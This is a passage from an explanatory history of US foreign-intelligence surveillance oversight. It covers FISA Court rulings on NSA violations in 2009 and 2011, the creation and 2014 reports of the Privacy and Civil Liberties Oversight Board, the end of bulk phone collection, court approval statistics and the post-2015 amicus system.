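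Walton concluded that the NSA had violated the search rules so often that this part of the program had "never functioned effectively". He acknowledged that collecting so many records about people under no investigation would ordinarily be reason enough to refuse an application. Judges had approved the program because officials swore it was vital and strict rules limited how the records could be used. The rules had failed, and he was not convinced of the program's value either. In nearly three years the NSA had sent the FBI 275 reports, and the government cited three new preliminary investigations as examples of the results. Walton didn't find opening a preliminary investigation particularly significant in itself.

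Even so, he let the NSA keep collecting the records, citing the government's repeated statements that they were vital to national security and the Court's earlier rulings that the program was lawful if the agency followed the rules. But apart from technical and compliance work, the NSA could now search the records only if the Court approved the search in advance or there was an imminent threat to human life. In an emergency, the government had to notify the Court by the end of the next business day. He also rejected the government's argument that new software made further measures unnecessary. He demanded a full account of the NSA's review, proof that the technical fixes worked, and a sworn explanation from the FBI Director of the program's value.

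This was a serious penalty for an agency that had searched the data every day. In November 2009, Walton still found the NSA's reports insufficient to settle his concerns about Americans' privacy, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. But the daily deliveries of phone records never stopped, and judges were still renewing the program when Eagan wrote her opinion in 2013.

### 2011: an unlawful part of Section 702

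Two years later, on May 2, 2011, while Judge John Bates was reviewing the yearly certifications, the government sent the Court a letter "clarifying" upstream collection. The judges had believed that the NSA acquired separate messages to or from a target, or that mentioned the target's address in certain specified ways. In fact, its devices acquired whole internet "transactions", which can bundle many messages, as when a webmail page loads a list of emails. If one message in the bundle contained a selector, the NSA got all of them. It had collected data this way since before the Court first approved a Section 702 certification in 2008.

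The government made the disclosure, but the NSA measured how many Americans' messages were involved only because Bates asked. He demanded written answers, sent follow-up questions through his staff, and told senior Justice Department officials in July that he might be unable to approve the collection. Until then, the NSA had maintained that it had never found a wholly domestic message in its upstream data. It drew a random sample of 50,440 transactions from the 13.25 million it had acquired in six months. Its staff read the 5,081 that bundled several messages and found ten that contained at least one message sent entirely within the United States. Bates inferred that the agency acquired between 2,000 and 10,000 bundles containing such messages each year.

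He then asked about transactions that held only one message. These could be domestic too, because an email between two Americans may travel through a foreign server, and the device would pick it up if it mentioned a selector. The NSA gave no estimate but conceded that the rate should be no higher than in the bundles. The Court therefore calculated one itself in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2011). It applied the bundles' rate of 10 in 5,081, or 0.197 percent, to the roughly 11.9 million single-message transactions and got about 23,000 domestic messages in six months, or as many as 46,000 a year. This was an upper estimate based on the agency's own sample, but no one had given the judges such a figure before.

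On October 3, 2011, Bates rejected the government's argument that it had not acquired these messages intentionally because it had tried to filter them out. He reasoned that the devices were working as designed and the NSA now knew what they would pick up. But the targeting procedures only had to prevent the intentional acquisition of messages that the NSA knew to be domestic when it acquired them, and its devices could not recognize the domestic messages that Congress had wanted to exclude. Bates therefore found that the procedures complied with the statute, though he thought the NSA had "circumvented the spirit" of it.

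Bates held, however, that the minimization procedures violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. Analysts who opened a bundle would not have to mark it or sort out the irrelevant messages, and the NSA would keep the whole bundle for at least five years unless someone recognized a domestic message in it. The government stressed that the protected messages were a tiny share of the total. Bates replied that tens of thousands a year was still a very large number, and that most of the messages at issue had no connection to a target except being in the same bundle.

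He wrote in a footnote that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed "a substantial misrepresentation" about the scope of a major collection program. The first disclosure concerned the phone program, and the second concerned the internet metadata program.

Bates gave the government 30 days to correct the faults or stop acquiring most of the bundles. The government chose to correct them, and new procedures took effect on October 31. They required the NSA to separate the riskiest transactions from the rest, let only specially trained analysts release them, and delete upstream data after two years instead of five. Bates approved the changes in November, and upstream collection continued "without interruption", according to the FISA Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2012).

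The older data posed a different problem, because it is a crime to use information from electronic surveillance that one knows the law did not authorize. The Court ordered the government to address that statute, and the government argued that it did not apply. But in April 2012 the government told the Court that the NSA had decided to purge all the upstream data it could identify from before October 31, 2011. The agency also restricted the use of earlier reports that might be based on unlawfully collected data.

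In the October ruling, Bates also approved new rules that allowed the NSA and the CIA to make US-person queries of Section 702 data, except upstream data, when the queries were reasonably likely to yield foreign intelligence. The old rules had effectively barred the NSA from making such queries. Bates reasoned that the Court had already accepted a similar rule for the FBI. None of this was public at the time. The government later released a redacted version of the opinion, and some of the filings became public only in 2016, after a lawsuit over records requests, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

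### Discipline or repair

One view is that the Court effectively restrained the agencies in these years. Walton took away the NSA's free use of its largest phone database, and Bates ruled part of a major program unconstitutional after a five-month inquiry. Another view is that the judges knew only what the agencies told them and repaired programs they should have ended. The internet metadata program is a good test of these views because it went wrong from the beginning and judges intervened several times.

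Soon after the 2004 order, the government admitted that the NSA had exceeded it. Officials who understood the limits had failed to explain them to the staff who ran the collection. Kollar-Kotelly asked whether the agency had also gathered kinds of data she had not approved. The Deputy Secretary of Defense replied that, according to the NSA's director, it never had. The Court renewed the program without the part where the violations had occurred and ordered the NSA's lawyers to make spot checks at least twice every 90 days. Later, the government blamed two months of unauthorized collection on a typing error in its application and asked the Court to correct its orders retroactively. The Court refused, and the NSA removed the data from its systems.

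These responses were firm, but they relied on a false assurance. When the phone violations came to light in 2009, Walton ordered the government to check whether the internet program had similar problems. The NSA reviewed the whole system, finishing in August, and found that it had been collecting unauthorized kinds of data since 2004 and that "virtually every" record contained some. Its lawyers had done spot checks for years without discovering this.

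The program's authorization lapsed that fall, and collection stopped. Bates allowed it to restart in July 2010, though he wrote that the NSA had continuously exceeded its authority and that the government's proposed expansion would "test the limits" of FISA. The government also wanted to use the data it had already gathered, whether or not the Court had authorized its collection. Bates granted the application in part and denied it in part. The new order let the NSA collect far more than before, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT ---- (Bates, J.) (July 2010)*. The program ended in 2011.

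The record supports the first view of how the judges acted after a disclosure. They rejected government arguments, extracted facts that the agencies had not gathered, and imposed restrictions that made the NSA lose access and data. The second view better explains why the violations lasted so long. In all three programs, the judges first learned of the problems from the executive branch, after the NSA had broken the rules or exceeded its authority for years. None of the three rulings made the NSA shut down a program, although Bates threatened to halt part of one.

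The judges had some reason not to order a halt. If officials were right about the danger, people might have died, and the Court had no independent way to judge that claim. Its dependence on the agencies for facts is harder to defend. Almost nine in ten of the numbers on the alert list lacked approval, so comparing the list with the NSA's record of approved numbers would have revealed the problem. Justice Department lawyers began to uncover it at a single briefing, while the judges had spent two and a half years receiving only written reports about the list and testimony that the reports were true.

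## 2004 to 2014: the privacy board is created, rebuilt and publishes its first reports

The FISA Court's judges relied on written reports from the NSA, but the government had a second overseer that could, in principle, have asked the agency directly how its programs worked. The idea came from the 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan panel that investigated the September 11, 2001, attacks. In July 2004 the commission observed that Americans had given their government enormous authority to fight terrorism and recommended a board within the executive branch to watch over civil liberties.

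President Bush responded in August 2004 with an executive order creating a board of government officials under the deputy attorney general. Many of its twenty-two representatives came from the Justice Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, whose work the board was supposed to question. The board met six times, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). In December, Congress replaced it with the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

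### A board inside the White House

The 2004 law placed the Board in the Executive Office of the President, under the president's "general supervision". The president chose all five members, needed the Senate's consent only for the chairman and vice chairman, and could dismiss any of them at will. Members could request classified records, but the Director of National Intelligence or the Attorney General could withhold them on national-security grounds, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts.

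The Board first met in March 2006 and soon reviewed the NSA's warrantless surveillance. In July 2007 its vice chairman, Alan Raul, told a House subcommittee that the members had found the NSA's compliance procedures "highly regimented and well-controlled" (House Judiciary Committee, *Privacy in the Hands of Government*, 2008). They were dismayed by the FBI, which had mishandled its use of national security letters, written demands for records that need no judge's approval. Raul's praise concerned the NSA program that intercepted calls and emails. By then the NSA had also been breaking the Court's rules for the phone records it collected for more than a year, and its overseers did not yet know.

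In early 2007 the members unanimously approved their first report to Congress. *White House Edits to Privacy Board's Report Spur Resignation* (Solomon and Nakashima, 2007) revealed that White House lawyers and aides then made more than 200 changes, most of them deletions. Some corrected grammar or small errors. Others removed the Board's plan to investigate how the Department of Homeland Security assigned "risk" ratings to travelers, and a passage disclosing that an intelligence official had reviewed "potentially problematic" programs. Another deleted passage said the Board had asked the president to order all agencies to cooperate with it. The members had asked partly because they had waited a long time for a briefing on the NSA's warrantless program.

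Lanny Davis, a Democrat on the Board who had worked in the Clinton White House, resigned on May 14. He objected especially to the removal of a passage on prosecutors' power to detain "material witnesses" in terrorism cases. White House lawyers feared that readers would connect the passage with a separate controversy over the firing of several federal prosecutors, but the White House had not called it secret or wrong. The White House counsel, Fred Fielding, restored the passage after members protested, and Davis signed the final version. Davis told the subcommittee that he still resigned because he did not want to ask Fielding to intervene every week or two.

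The White House spokeswoman called the editing standard procedure for documents the president's office sends to Congress. A Board official insisted that the edits had not changed the conclusions, according to Roll Call's *White House Vets Privacy Report* (2007). Representative Chris Cannon, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that the vast majority of the edits were typographical or stylistic. He may have been right, but a single deletion can remove a planned investigation from a report. Davis accused nobody of bad faith, and wrote in HuffPost's *Why I Resigned From the President's Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* that the White House sincerely believed the 2004 law gave it control over the Board's written work. That belief was reasonable given the law's wording.

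Raul defended the arrangement, arguing that working inside the White House gave members unusual access to policymakers and that an independent agency would second-guess decisions without understanding the alternatives. He thought Congress should do the independent oversight itself. Access was a real advantage, though the long wait for the NSA briefing suggests it was smaller than he claimed.

### What Congress changed in 2007

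In August 2007 Congress moved the Board out of the president's office and made it an independent agency within the executive branch. It extended Senate confirmation to all five seats, added the six-year terms and the limit on members from one party, and required the president to consult the other party's leaders before choosing members from outside his own. Congress also deleted the language that placed the Board under the president's "general supervision" and said members served at his pleasure. But it did not explicitly limit his power to remove members, an omission that led to a lawsuit in 2025.

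The editing of the first report was a main reason for these changes. Representative Rush Holt said the lack of independence had "clearly undermined" the Board as a civil liberties watchdog. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Brief of Members of Congress as Amici Curiae* (2025) collects this and similar statements. The brief supports the members removed in 2025, but the quotations come from the 2007 debates.

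Since then, the Board's powers have mostly been to obtain information and publish it. It may see "all relevant records" of any executive agency, including classified ones, and may interview the agency's staff. If an agency unreasonably refuses, the Board reports this to the agency's head, who must provide whatever the Board determines it needs. The 2007 law dropped the 2004 law's national-security exceptions. It also directed the Board to advise on both proposed and existing laws and policies, to report to Congress and the president at least twice a year, and to include any minority views in its reports.

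The Board can't order an agency to stop a program or change a rule, fine anyone, or declassify its own findings. The law sets no penalty for an agency head who withholds a file. Congress considered letting the Board issue its own subpoenas but kept the requirement that it go through the Attorney General. The Board's main task is to review what the government does to protect the country from terrorism, which excludes intelligence programs without that purpose.

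### Five empty seats

The old members' terms ended on January 30, 2008, and for more than four years nobody took their places. President Bush made nominations that year, but the Senate confirmed none of them. President Obama named his first two candidates only in December 2010 and the rest a year later. In August 2012 the Senate confirmed the four part-time members: Rachel Brand, Elisebeth Collins Cook, James Dempsey and Patricia Wald.

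The Board therefore had no members when Judge Walton learned of the phone-record violations in 2009, or when Judge Bates ruled part of Section 702 collection unlawful in 2011. The redesign had made the seats harder to fill because every seat now required a nomination and a Senate vote, whereas under the 2004 law a president could appoint three members on his own. A president who neglected the Board, or senators who disliked his nominees, could keep it from working without abolishing it.

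The chairman's confirmation took the longest. Obama nominated David Medine, a privacy lawyer, in December 2011. Republicans opposed him, and the Senate confirmed him by 53 votes to 45 on May 7, 2013. By law, the chairman was the only full-time member and was responsible for hiring staff, so the delay also made it slower to set up an office. Medine took his oath on May 29. A week later, *The Guardian* revealed the phone program in the first article based on Edward Snowden's leaks.

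### The phone-records report

Thirteen senators from both parties asked the Board on June 12 to investigate the phone program and Section 702. Nine days later, Obama met the members and asked them to review conflicts between counterterrorism and American values. The Board was not well equipped for this work. Even in January 2014, it had two permanent employees, and its part-time members could work only 60 days a year.

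The members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board received classified briefings from the NSA, the FBI, the CIA and other agencies, and watched a demonstration of the phone program at the NSA. They read secret FISA Court opinions and inspectors general's reports. They also talked to companies that had received the Court's orders and held two public events, where former judges of the Court, technologists, civil liberties lawyers and government officials spoke. The Board sent the intelligence agencies its factual account of the program's effectiveness for correction, but not its conclusions. In January it gave the White House near-final drafts of its report, and Obama heard the members' views in person. The Board said that nobody outside it reviewed the report's substance and that the classification review changed nothing in its analysis. Seven years earlier, White House aides had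 rewritten a Board report without telling the members.

On January 23, 2014, Medine, Dempsey and Wald concluded that Section 215 of the Patriot Act did not authorize the program. They gave four reasons:

- The records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them.
- Treating the whole country's calls as "relevant" emptied the word of meaning, which was their answer to the theory the Court had accepted since 2004.
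- The statute covered records that a company already had, but the orders required phone companies to hand over new records every day.
- The statute let the FBI obtain records for its own investigations and gave the NSA no power to collect anything.

The third and fourth reasons rest on what the statute says about who may collect records and what they may collect, and don't depend on a theory of relevance. The majority also found that the program violated the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, a separate law that bars phone companies from giving customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, which did not include Section 215 orders. The government argued that Congress had approved the program by extending Section 215 twice while the program was running. The majority answered that an extension could not override the plain words of a statute, and that the public could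 not hold legislators responsible for an interpretation it had never seen.

### Twelve success stories

The members examined the government's best cases to judge whether the program worked. After the leaks, the intelligence agencies had listed 54 counterterrorism events in which the phone program or Section 702 had "contributed to a success story". Twelve involved the phone records. For each of the twelve, the members asked what the records had added and whether investigators could have learned the same thing by requesting particular suspects' records.

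They first set out the archive's advantages over ordinary requests. It was faster, held five years of calls, and let analysts follow contacts through several steps, or "hops". Suppose suspect A calls B, who is unknown to investigators, and B calls C, whom the NSA is already watching. An investigator with only A's records might never look at B, but the archive would show the link between A and C at once.

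The twelve cases did not show that these advantages produced results. In five, the records helped to indicate that a foreign plot had no American connection. In seven, they added or confirmed details about people the government already knew, and four involved urgent leads (a case could count in more than one group). The records helped to identify an unknown suspect in at most one case, and they never directly helped to discover or disrupt a plot. The board reported that it had "not identified a single instance" in which the program made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States.

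Officials had often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway in defense of the phone archive. The NSA discovered the plot by intercepting emails from Najibullah Zazi, in Colorado, to an Al Qaeda courier in Pakistan. The archive's one concrete contribution was a previously unknown phone number for an accomplice whom the FBI had already found by other means. The archive turned up a suspect in only one case, when an NSA tip led the FBI to Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man who was sending money to the Somali group Al Shabaab. The FBI had investigated him before, his number had already come up in its open investigations, and he was not planning an attack.

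The government also argued that the archive might have prevented the September 11 attacks. One of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had called an Al Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in 2000, and the NSA listened without knowing where he was. But the NSA knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked American phone companies who was calling it, without collecting everyone else's records. The CIA also knew that Mihdhar had a visa for the United States and did not tell the FBI.

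This test went well beyond what the Court had done. In 2009 Walton had demanded a sworn explanation of the program's value, but the Board examined the cases behind such statements. Its evidence still came mostly from the agencies. Because they had a strong incentive to offer their best examples, a weak list was strong evidence against the program.

The majority recommended that the government end the program and, after a short transition, delete the records. All five members agreed on immediate limits while the program continued. The NSA would keep records for three years instead of five, tell the Court after each search why it had suspected the number, and follow contacts for two hops instead of three. The last change mattered most because it greatly reduced how many people a search could reach. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, three hops would reach about a million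 people and two hops about ten thousand.

### The dissents

Brand and Cook, the two Republicans, thought the government's reading of Section 215 was reasonable, though Brand called the question difficult. Cook counted at least fifteen federal judges who had authorized the program. Brand doubted that the Board could add anything to a question that courts were already deciding with full arguments from both sides. She also thought it unfair and demoralizing to tell officials that they had been acting unlawfully for years when judges had told them the opposite.

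Brand and Cook also disagreed with the majority about the program's value. Brand weighed the likely harm against the likely benefit. She noted that the records held numbers without names and that people looked at only a tiny fraction of them, and she argued that the archive might prove useful only when the next large plot came. Cook thought that ruling out an American connection, which the majority treated as a minor benefit, helped investigators concentrate on real threats.

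A tool for rare disasters can be worth having even if it has produced nothing in seven years. But the majority pointed out that the program had given no advance warning of the subway plot or of the failed bombings of an airliner on Christmas Day and a car in Times Square. Supporters of such a tool should also be able to name a case in which it would be needed. The dissenters' main example was September 11, but a request about one phone number would have been enough in that case.

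Cook exposed a weak point in the majority's position by asking why an unlawful program should continue for even a short transition. The majority thought the government might need time to arrange alternatives. It was deferring to the government on the remedy, as judges had in 2009 and 2011, although the Board at least wanted the program to end.

### The Section 702 report

The Board's second report, published on July 2, 2014, was far more favorable to the government. All five members accepted the core of Section 702, which was the collection of messages of particular foreigners abroad under rules that the FISA Court had approved. They found that the statute clearly authorized collection from internet companies, and thought it could permissibly be read to allow the upstream collection that Bates had examined, including messages that merely mentioned a target's address. They also considered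 the core of the program reasonable under the Fourth Amendment.

The Board had stronger evidence that the Section 702 program worked. The program had supplied the emails that exposed the subway plot, and the Board found that it had helped to discover other plots and previously unknown suspects. Congress had also written this program into law, whereas the phone program depended on a secret interpretation of a general power to obtain business records.

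The Board still thought that parts of the program came close to being unconstitutional. Its concerns were the unknown number of messages the program inevitably gathers from Americans who write to foreigners, the collection of messages about a target, and US-person queries. It made ten recommendations, including that the NSA count some of the Americans' messages and that analysts explain in writing why a US-person query was likely to produce foreign intelligence. None of the ten would have stopped any collection. Medine and Wald wanted a judge to approve the names or addresses used in such queries, but they could not win a third vote.

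Civil liberties groups were disappointed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the Board had focused on how the NSA filtered and searched its data and had passed over the NSA's initial scanning of vast numbers of people's traffic. The American Civil Liberties Union called the report weak. The criticism is strongest on US-person queries and on the missing count, since the Board judged the program reasonable without knowing how many Americans it affected and left the NSA to do the measuring while collection continued. It is harder to accuse the members of simply deferring to the government on the law, because six months earlier, after hearing many of the same critics, they had rejected its reading of another statute.

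### Why the Board refused what the Court approved

A FISA Court judge renewed the phone program again on January 3, 2014, less than three weeks before the Board called it unlawful. The Board may have reached a different conclusion because it heard from outsiders. Former FISA Court judges told its members that they were comfortable hearing only from the government on individual wiretaps, but that opposing views would have greatly helped them with new programs. For years, outsiders couldn't argue against the phone program because they didn't know it existed. But hearing opposing views didn't lead everyone to find the program unlawful. A federal judge in New York heard the ACLU's case against it in open court and upheld it in December 2013, and Brand and Cook disagreed with the Board's finding after hearing the same witnesses as their colleagues.

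The Board's test of the program's usefulness explains its recommendation to end the program better than it explains its legal finding, because usefulness doesn't determine whether a program is lawful. But the Court had let sworn claims of usefulness influence its rulings, including Walton's in 2009. Once the Board had examined the evidence behind those claims, its members had less reason to stretch the statute's meaning to save the program.

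Publicity mattered most in getting the Board to examine the phone program at all. Before the leak, its four members had made Section 702 a priority, not the phone program. Afterward, senators demanded a public report, the government confirmed the program's existence, and the agencies produced the list of successes that the Board disputed in detail. Without the leak, the members might have written a classified report on the phone records, or none. But publicity can't fully explain the Board's criticism, since FISA Court judges kept approving the program after it became public.

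The Board's lack of power may also have made it easier to find against the program. A judge who refused a renewal would have cut off the records within weeks, despite sworn warnings about terrorism and colleagues' earlier rulings. The Board could call the program unlawful and leave the president and Congress to decide how to end it. Chance also played a part. The four part-time members split evenly on the legal question, so if the Senate had delayed Medine's confirmation for another year, the Board might not have found against the program.

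### The end of bulk phone collection

The finding was not binding, and the NSA continued to collect the records. On January 17, 2014, after hearing the board members' conclusions but before they published them, Obama limited searches to two hops and said he wanted the government to stop holding the records itself. Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine*, presented the report to the House Judiciary Committee on February 4. The Senate Judiciary Committee held its hearing, *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2014), eight days later.

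In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York reversed the ruling that had upheld the program. It agreed with the Board that the government's interpretation did not fit the statute, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia notes. The decision weakened Brand's objection that the Board had nothing useful to say about the law. Section 215 was due to expire on June 1, so opponents of the program could block an extension until they got changes.

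On June 2, 2015, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection under Section 215 and left the call records with the phone companies. To get them, the government needed a court order based on a specific term, such as a suspect's number, and could collect records only within two hops of that term. The act also created the panel from which the FISA Court chooses an amicus. The NSA stopped its bulk collection that November, twenty-two months after the Board called it unlawful.

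The Brennan Center for Justice brief calls the Board's report "instrumental" in this decision. Senators often quoted the report in the debate, especially its finding that the program had produced little of value. But the leak, the appeals court's ruling and the approaching deadline also pushed Congress toward the decision, so the Board's separate effect is hard to measure. Its clearest contribution was evidence from people who had seen the classified cases, which the program's opponents in Congress could not have gathered themselves.

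In December 2015 Congress reduced the Board's access to such evidence. It declared in an intelligence law that the Board's right to see records did not extend to covert action, meaning secret operations abroad in which the United States hides its role.

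## 2013 to 2025: what approval figures and outside lawyers show about the court's deference

After the phone program became public in June 2013, critics called the FISA Court a "rubber stamp" and pointed to its approval rate, which press reports put above 99 percent. The judges answered that this rate left out most of their work. Official figures published since then largely support the judges, but a court can revise many applications and still accept the government's facts and legal theories. In 2015, Congress tried to address the court's acceptance of those legal theories by telling the judges to hear from outside lawyers in some cases.

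### Twenty-one refusals in forty years

The Court rejected 21 applications in the roughly four decades before President Trump took office in January 2017, according to The Washington Times (2018). In 2017 it denied 26 of 1,614 applications in full and 50 in part.

The 21 refusals and the 26 come largely from different ways of counting, so the judges had not necessarily become that much stricter. For most of the Court's history, the public figures came from the Justice Department, which counts only final applications. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 required the courts' Administrative Office to publish a separate count, which also records a denial when the government drops a request after learning that the judge won't approve it.

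Comparing the office's own figures from year to year is safer. The Court approved 79 percent of applications without changes in 2016 and 71 percent in 2017. Full and partial denials made up less than 5 percent of the 2017 total, so judges must have approved nearly all the rest with changes.

By 2024 the number of applications had fallen to 352, not counting Section 702 certifications. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reported that judges granted 267 of them, or about 76 percent, without substantive changes to the proposed orders. They denied 15 in part and none in full.

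### How the changes disappear

The two official counts differ in how they treat drafts the government shows the Court before filing. The Justice Department starts counting at the signed version, after most of the argument is over.

The Administrative Office reported that judges modified all three proposed orders for business records requested in 2025, while the Justice Department reported that they modified none. Both counts can be accurate because the department counts only changes that judges made after the final filing.

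The same thing happens on a larger scale with wiretaps and physical searches. The Department of Justice (2026) gave Congress both sets of figures for 2025. The Administrative Office counted 257 proposed applications. Judges granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, and denied 15 in part and three in full, so they changed or refused 100, or 39 percent.

The department counted 254 final applications. The difference of three matches the three full denials, which suggests that the government dropped those requests before filing them. Of the 254, 250 were for electronic surveillance. The Court approved all 250 and modified the orders in only eight. The 100 percent approval rate and the 39 percent rate of change describe nearly the same applications.

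Suppose the FBI's draft asks to monitor a suspect's phone and a laptop, and the judge sees no evidence that the suspect uses the laptop. The government removes the laptop and files a final application for the phone alone, which the judge signs as written. The Administrative Office would record a partial denial, because the judge allowed only the phone. The Justice Department would record an approval without changes.

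In 2024, judges granted about 74 percent of wiretap and search applications as proposed, compared with 61 percent in 2025. The drop could mean that judges became more demanding or that the government sent them weaker drafts.

### Judge Walton's letter

None of these detailed counts existed in 2013, when senators asked the Court how it worked. Judge Walton replied in July that the familiar statistics missed the many applications that the government altered or withheld, often after hearing that a judge would not approve them. The Court had only just begun to track such changes. In October, Walton reported that 24.4 percent of submissions from July through September 2013 had undergone substantive changes because of the Court's questions or actions.

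He excluded corrections of typing errors and said he had every reason to think the three months were typical. He also warned that it could be a judgment call whether a change was substantial and whether the Court alone had caused it. Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies* reports a similar estimate of about 20 percent from Judge James Boasberg, who later served on the Court. As an example of the judges' questions, Boasberg described asking how the government knew that the target, and not his wife, would use a particular computer.

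Stephen Vladeck, a law professor, told CIO, a technology magazine, that the data were "practically useless" without a better sense of what the judges had demanded. The Administrative Office's definitions support his criticism. The office counts a modified order the same way whether the judge shortens the surveillance, narrows the description of a target, rewrites the minimization procedures or merely asks for an additional report.

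But the definitions also leave out some scrutiny. If a judge doubts probable cause and the government responds by adding facts to its application, the office counts a modification only if the proposed order also changes. Walton's 24.4 percent included changes to the information in an application, so it is not directly comparable to the office's later percentages.

Walton's letters gave critics another argument. He explained that the Court's staff might meet government lawyers two or three times a week, and Texas Public Radio (2013) observed that this could make the Court look "hand in glove" with them. Until 2009, the Court also had its offices in the Justice Department's headquarters. In quieter periods, though, they met only once or twice a month, and the Court typically called the meetings to discuss something unusual, such as a new surveillance technique. The staff have to ask questions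 to examine a request, and they can only ask the government's lawyers.

### The comparison with criminal wiretaps

Walton pointed out that judges almost never refuse ordinary criminal wiretaps either. From 2008 through 2012, they turned down five of 13,593 applications, or about one in 2,700. The FISA Court refused a larger share, even by the Justice Department's count. Other federal courts also see proposed applications before the final ones, so prosecutors can fix or abandon weak requests. A near-perfect approval rate therefore doesn't show, by itself, that secrecy has made judges compliant.

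FISA orders compare less well with ordinary warrants after approval. Patel and Koreh (2022) explain in *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* that the target of an ordinary warrant must receive notice and can challenge the warrant. A defense lawyer may then find an error that the judge missed, so a prosecutor who expects a challenge has a reason to check the application carefully. The target of a FISA order usually never hears of it. In 2025 the government gave notice in only six criminal proceedings that it intended to use certain FISA information, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

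High approval rates are easier to accept when someone can check the approvals later. In the FISA Court, the judge's first review of an application is often the only one by anyone outside the executive branch.

Walton's defense also doesn't show whether the applications were true. If a careful judge asks why a draft offers no evidence about the laptop and an agent then invents some, the question may make a false application more convincing. The court's judges had accepted the false statements that the government admitted in 2000, and serious misstatements later turned up in applications to wiretap a former Trump campaign adviser.

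The number of modified orders also cannot show whether the legal theory behind them was sound. If a judge had shortened an order for bulk phone records or required more reports, the Administrative Office would have listed the order as modified, even though it still depended on the claim that everyone's calls were "relevant" to terrorism investigations.

### The compromise of 2015

President Obama acknowledged part of this problem in August 2013, when he said that a judge reviewing a whole surveillance program "only hears one side of the story". Some reformers wanted an independent advocate to oppose the government in the Court. A 2014 Senate bill would have created special advocates, chosen in consultation with the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, with a duty to argue for legal interpretations that protected privacy.

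Judge Bates, who had ruled against the NSA in 2011, opposed that bill. By then director of the Administrative Office, he wrote to Congress that he preferred the House's weaker version. Alex Kozinski, the chief judge of a federal appeals court, wrote that he disapproved of Bates's intervention. The USA FREEDOM Act largely followed the House version, which let the judges decide whether to hear from an outsider.

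Under the act, a judge must appoint an amicus when an application presents "a novel or significant interpretation of the law", unless the judge finds that an appointment is "not appropriate". The judge decides whether an interpretation is novel or significant, and does not have to explain a finding that an appointment is inappropriate. A judge may also appoint an amicus in any other case, for instance to explain a technology.

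The FISA Court and the Court of Review must designate at least five people for this work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)*. Candidates, whom the Board may recommend, need expertise in privacy, intelligence collection, communications technology or another useful field. The judges have mostly picked lawyers who once held senior national-security or prosecution jobs in the government. Patel and Koreh think this choice feeds a perception that the judges would rather not hear arguments for civil liberties, though they don't doubt these lawyers' ability to make them.

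An appointed amicus may read the application, the relevant precedents and anything else the judge considers pertinent, but can see classified material only as far as national security allows. The government can also withhold privileged information. The amicus can therefore challenge the government's reasoning much more effectively than its facts. If an agent has left something out of the file, the amicus has no client who can supply it.

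An amicus who loses can't appeal or formally ask the Court to refer a legal question to the Court of Review. EPIC's *Reforming 702 Strengthening FISA Amici* calls this a "one-way ratchet" because only the government can appeal. Judges can refer questions to the Court of Review themselves, and have done so, but a judge who has just approved an application may see little need to. *Procedural Protections in a Secret Court* (2024) proposes letting amici flag approvals for the Court of Review, which would choose which to hear.

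In April 2024, Congress strengthened the rule for Section 702 by requiring judges to appoint an amicus for every certification, even one that raised no new legal question, unless an appointment would be inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. In cases with an amicus, Congress also required the judge to rule within 60 days of the government's submission or the appointment, whichever came first. Section 702 expired in June 2026, so the government cannot submit new certifications under the stronger rule unless Congress revives the program.

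### Cases without an amicus

Judges have used amici far more since 2015 than they did before. From 1979 until the 2013 leaks, the FISA courts are known to have accepted two amicus briefs, both in the 2002 appeal. Patel and Koreh counted 17 appointments in 13 cases during roughly the first five years of the new system. EPIC put the total at 25 by the end of 2021, and the Administrative Office reported seven appointments of five people in 2024. The office counts each appointment separately, so three lawyers in one case count three times. Mauskopf (2021), then the office's director, told Congress that the office's report for 2020 had missed one appointment.

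Outsiders don't know how many cases met the law's standard for an appointment, so they can't tell whether 25 appointments was a lot. John Cline, a defense lawyer the courts designated in November 2015, thought it was too few. He resigned after more than two years without a case and wrote that some of the other designated lawyers hadn't had one either.

A few published opinions support his complaint. Section 215, the legal basis for bulk phone collection, expired shortly before the USA FREEDOM Act passed in June 2015, and the government asked to continue the collection during the new law's 180-day transition. Judge Dennis Saylor conceded that the request raised a new legal question, but he appointed no amicus because he thought the question had "only a single reasonable or rational outcome". He ruled for the government.

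He may have been right about the outcome, since Congress had plainly intended a gradual transition. But his reason could excuse a judge from hearing an opponent whenever the government's brief was convincing enough. Congress had chosen novelty and significance as the test, and a question's novelty doesn't depend on how difficult it is.

That December, Judge Thomas Hogan approved the first application for phone records under the new law. Each request now had to include a "specific selection term", the suspect's number or other identifier, and civil liberties groups had spent months arguing about how broadly the government could interpret that phrase. Hogan's published opinion does not indicate that he considered appointing an amicus on this point.

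An amicus could also have asked about the second hop. Phone companies sent the NSA the numbers that had been in contact with a suspect. The NSA then used its own databases to help decide which numbers to send back for the second hop, so it had a good deal of control over how far the search spread. In June 2018 the NSA disclosed that it had received records the Court had not authorized, and announced that it would delete everything it had collected under the program since 2015. It suspended the program in 2019. An amicus might not have foreseen the technical failures, but would have had a reason to ask how the system worked.

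The prospect of an amicus may sometimes be enough to change the government's plans. The government withdrew three requests in 2017 rather than face review by one, according to the national-security blog emptywheel's *In 2017 the Government Withdrew Three FISA Collection Requests* (2018). The government may have had other reasons too. The Administrative Office now reports cases in which the government drops or rewrites a request after the Court raises the possibility of an amicus, and it found none in 2024.

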